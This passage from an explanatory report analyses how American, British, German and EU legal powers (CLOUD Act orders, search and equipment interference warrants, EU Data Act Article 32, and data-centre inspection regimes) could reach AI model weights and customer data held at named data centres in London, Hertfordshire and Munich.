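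At Docklands, the second step also includes China, whose National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work. Beijing could therefore give Shagang an order, but Shagang can't log in and could only pass the order on to a landlord, which can't log in either.

### The CLOUD Act and model weights

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider must disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored (U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) treats this test as replacing one based on where data is stored. The act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft that a US warrant for the emails did not apply in Ireland, and Congress changed the law before the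 Supreme Court could decide the case.

Possession and custody roughly mean that the company has the data on systems it runs. Control is broader: American courts usually require a legal right to obtain the data on demand, but some require only the practical ability to obtain it. A parent company can therefore control files that only its subsidiary has ever stored. CoreWeave would probably meet the test at Docklands, because its own administrators run the servers.

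Besides requiring control, the Act applies only to communications services and companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, and only to the contents of communications and records about customers. American law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any data sent over a network. The law also covers files that a customer uploads for storage or processing. Model weights that a developer had uploaded to CoreWeave would therefore probably be covered, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

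The Act is a poor fit for Google's own Gemini weights, because no customer supplied them. This gives Google little protection, since American prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena instead, and American courts have long made companies produce their own documents held abroad. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a law review article, lists several such routes, including subpoenas, treaty requests and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers intelligence gathering.

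The US government rarely needs the European copy of a closed US model, because the developer has the same weights in the United States. US orders for access to European sites matter more for data that exists only there, such as a British bank's questions to the model or a German manufacturer's customised version.

The same article argues that a cloud's design can determine whether an American order works. In what it calls a Data Trust cloud, a local company controls access to the data, including the American provider's access. T-Systems had this role in Microsoft's German cloud, which Microsoft closed in 2021. Delos Cloud has a similar design.

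The US Department of Justice also acknowledges that one government can order a provider to disclose data while another restricts its disclosure. The CLOUD Act lets the United States sign agreements that remove this conflict. The department's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* explains that under such an agreement the other country's law will not block a lawful order. Britain has had an agreement since October 2022, but British authorities can't use it to target an American company, so they would need other powers to get Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights. Germany has no agreement, and EU-US talks don't seem to have produced one.

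### British powers

Police in England can ask a magistrate for a warrant to search premises for evidence of a serious crime. Files that a cloud operator holds in confidence for a customer have extra protection, so the police would normally have to ask a more senior judge to order the operator to produce them. In Lanarkshire, which comes under Scottish law, a sheriff usually grants the warrant.

An ordinary search is not secret, because officers have to give a copy of the warrant to the occupier or whoever is in charge of the premises. At night, that might be one of Global Switch's guards. Officers don't have to tell the company that owns the weights. If the files are encrypted, the police can seek a notice requiring whoever has the key to decrypt them or hand the key over.

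An equipment interference warrant is more intrusive. It allows officials to hack into a computer or physically handle it to obtain communications or any other information, which could include model weights. Intelligence agencies get these warrants from a minister and police forces get them from a senior officer. A judicial commissioner must approve the warrant first, except in urgent cases. Telecommunications operators can be made to help. The definition of an operator is wide and probably includes Google and CoreWeave, but it is doubtful whether it includes a company that only rents out space. Anyone who helps with a warrant commits an offence if they reveal it without permission.

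A technical capability notice makes an operator maintain the means to carry out future warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator has applied. The notice doesn't authorise officials to take anything. A minister issues it with a judicial commissioner's approval, and the operator normally has to keep it secret. In 2025, press reports revealed that Apple had received one for its online storage service, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for that service from British users.

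A similar notice could require CoreWeave to keep a way of decrypting files that it had encrypted. It would be much less useful against a developer's own encryption if CoreWeave had never had the key. The government would then have to deal with the developer, which may have no servers or senior staff in Britain. (The National Security and Investment Act is no help here, since it concerns who may buy a company.)

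### German and EU powers

German investigators can search a company's premises even if the company is not a suspect, as long as specific facts suggest the evidence is there. A judge normally has to approve the search and the seizure, though prosecutors can act alone if waiting would put the evidence at risk. German courts accept that investigators can seize data as well as objects. Investigators should usually take a copy if that is enough, because removing a server in Munich would also stop the work of customers unconnected to the case.

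Since 2021, German judges have also been able to delay telling a suspect about a seizure in cases of serious crime, and to temporarily forbid the company that held the evidence from telling anyone else. T-Systems could therefore hand over a customer's file and be legally barred from warning the customer.

Other EU countries can now order T-Systems to hand over stored data too. Under the EU's electronic evidence rules, which apply from August 2026, a judge in France or Spain can send an order to a provider's office in another member state, and the provider normally has ten days to comply. The rules also cover American cloud companies that serve EU customers, but British police cannot use them.

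Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU Data Act has required cloud providers to take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent governments outside the EU, including Britain's, from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. Model weights are mostly non-personal data, but weights that contain memorised personal details may also come under the EU's privacy rules.

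The article doesn't ban every disclosure. A provider may obey a foreign order that rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Without an agreement, it may comply only if:

- the foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific
- a court in that country can review the provider's objection
- that court can take account of interests that EU law protects, such as trade secrets.

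Even then, the provider must hand over as little as possible. It must also tell the customer before it complies, except where law enforcement requires secrecy. The exception matters because the orders that worry customers most are often issued in criminal investigations.

American criminal orders could well meet these conditions, because they usually name a particular account and a provider can challenge them in court. Article 32 therefore protects better against a sweeping or poorly justified demand than against a narrow warrant. It doesn't protect data in Crawley, Docklands or Waltham Cross, because Britain has left the EU.

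### Officials who can inspect the buildings

Data centres have been part of Britain's critical national infrastructure since September 2024, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). That status gave nobody a right to enter them, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and UK Parliament records that it passed its third reading in the Commons in June 2026. It is close to becoming law but is not law yet. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026).

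The bill would put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of data centres. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, the rules would cover sites that supply at least 1 megawatt to IT equipment, or 10 megawatts if only the owner uses the site. An eight-chip AI server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so about a hundred would reach the lower threshold. Waltham Cross would meet either threshold if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, and the landlords' sites at Crawley and Docklands should easily meet the lower one. Lanarkshire should also qualify once it is running.

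Ofcom would be able to demand information, interview staff, carry out inspections and enter the premises. These powers won't take effect as soon as the bill becomes law, because they also need secondary legislation. According to the factsheet, services that handle the government's secret or top secret data would be exempt, and the Ministry of Defence's Google system may well be one of them.

Under the *Power of inspection* in the current regulations, inspectors of other essential services, such as energy and water companies, can enter at any reasonable time, copy information and remove equipment. They can do so only to check whether a company is complying with the regulations or to investigate a possible failure. If the same limits apply to data centres, an Ofcom inspector could examine Global Switch's door logs or remove a faulty badge reader, but would have no right to collect a model for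 the intelligence services.

The Information Commissioner has the same power to inspect the larger cloud companies, which probably include CoreWeave and Google. British officials can therefore probably inspect the companies that run the servers now, but they can't inspect the landlords, who control physical entry, until the bill takes effect. The bill would help model developers because Ofcom would check guards and locks that developers can't check themselves.

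According to Business Quarter, data-centre operators would also have to report a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and tell the customers it had probably harmed. If intruders got into a hall at Docklands, Global Switch would presumably tell CoreWeave, and the developer would depend on CoreWeave to pass on the warning.

Part 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, would let a minister direct regulated companies on national security grounds. A direction might require a landlord to replace a supplier or tighten entry to a data hall. This would be an awkward way to obtain model weights, because the government has other powers designed for collecting data.

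The British government added a clause on AI in October 2026. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models. On Smith's reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith criticises the clause and worries that it will delay British access to new models. It is unclear what remains of the clause after the latest votes. Testing a model doesn't require a copy of the weights, but a regulator with this power would have a reason to ask about them.

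Germany's new cybersecurity law took effect in December 2025 and covers large cloud and data-centre companies. The BSI, the federal information security office, can order audits and enter business premises during normal working hours to check compliance. Telekom is certainly large enough to be covered. Polarise is much smaller, but Germany's rules for critical facilities have covered rented data-centre space of 3.5 megawatts or more, and the Munich site is growing to 20 megawatts.

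A separate German law on the physical protection of critical facilities, passed in early 2026, largely leaves digital infrastructure to the cybersecurity law, so the BSI remains the main authority for the Tucherpark. BSI inspectors can look at records and security measures, but as in Britain, their job is to check compliance. Investigators who wanted a customer's model would need a seizure order.

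### One order for the weights, at three sites

Suppose a hacker used a closed US model running at Docklands, Waltham Cross and Munich to attack hospitals in several countries, though nobody has shown that such a model runs at these sites. Investigators want a copy of the exact version the hacker used, to test how much it helped. Local investigators would go to the authorities in their own country, and American prosecutors would go to an American court.

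At Docklands, British police would serve an order on CoreWeave, most likely at its European headquarters in London. CoreWeave could comply if its administrators could read the weights on a drive or in a server's memory. If the developer kept the key and confidential computing worked as intended, CoreWeave could produce only an encrypted file. Global Switch could let the police into the hall but couldn't produce the weights.

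If the British authorities used an equipment interference warrant instead, CoreWeave would have to keep it secret, and the developer might never find out. Global Switch might not find out either, because CoreWeave can copy the files over the network without sending anyone to the building.

American prosecutors would serve an order on either the developer or CoreWeave in New Jersey. Here too, CoreWeave's engineers could copy the weights remotely. The delayed-notice section of the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) lets a court temporarily bar a provider from warning its customer. The landlord would not see the copying, and the British government might never learn that a copy of the weights had left London.

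At Waltham Cross, Google is the only company a government could serve with an order. It has both the weights and the keys, so it can comply. As the owner of the weights, Google would know about the access unless officials hacked in without its help, but only a few lawyers and engineers would need to know. The site's technicians and Google's cloud customers would probably not be told.

If the British police served an order on Google's British subsidiary, it might reply that only its American parent controls Gemini. The police could then serve the parent or search the Waltham Cross data centre. A search would be a poor choice, because they would still need Google to decrypt the drives. American prosecutors would serve Google in California and take a copy of the model there, without involving Waltham Cross.

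In Munich, a German court would send the order to T-Systems. T-Systems could comply if it held a readable copy, but it might not have one if the customer had rented only the chips and kept the encryption key. Polarise might have to let the police into the data centre. If the judge ordered secrecy, the developer would not learn of the seizure at first, and might never learn of it if nobody had to notify it later.

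US prosecutors would serve the order on the developer in the United States rather than on the Munich site. The developer could hand over its own copy of the weights without T-Systems or the German government knowing. Hosting a closed American model on a German company's servers therefore does little to keep the weights from the US government. It gives more protection to data that no American company has, such as a German manufacturer's designs or the SOOFI model before its release.

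### Whether a German operator is beyond American reach

T-Systems is German, but its parent, Deutsche Telekom, has too much business in the United States to ignore American courts. Deutsche Telekom owns just over half of T-Mobile US, one of the three big American mobile networks, which brings in roughly two thirds of the group's revenue.

An American court can order access only if it has authority over the company it addresses and that company controls the data. T-Mobile US is clearly under the court's authority but has no evident right to demand files from T-Systems in Munich. Telekom and T-Systems control the data, but the court's authority over them is doubtful. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a German carmaker could not be sued in California over events in Argentina just because it had an American subsidiary. Prosecutors would need a closer connection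 to the United States, such as T-Systems having sold the computing time in Munich to an American customer.

If a US court ordered T-Systems to hand over the data, the company could cite Article 32 as a reason to object. Germany has no CLOUD Act agreement with the US that would remove the conflict between their laws, so the American judge would have to weigh the two countries' interests. It would be less risky for the prosecutors to ask the German authorities for help under the existing treaty. That takes longer, but a German judge would then decide on the request.

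The US government can also put pressure on Telekom without a court order. When T-Mobile US was seeking approval for its merger with Sprint in 2018, Reuters reported that the two companies expected their chances to improve if their foreign owners, including Telekom, stopped using equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Telekom's need for Nvidia's chips gives the US government another means of pressure. The government can also cut off a model entirely. According to the legal site Lawfare, it used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks.

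The US might be able to obtain data that only T-Systems holds in Munich, but the process would be slow and uncertain, and would likely end up before a German judge. The data is therefore much better protected there than it would be with CoreWeave or Google.

Delos Cloud may be more exposed than the Munich data centre, even though the German state is its main customer. Its parent company, SAP, has a large American business and a New York Stock Exchange listing, and may well have a legal right to obtain Delos's files. At Telekom, by contrast, the American company is the subsidiary. A public authority that wants protection from American orders should ask SAP whether it can obtain data from Delos without the authority's consent.
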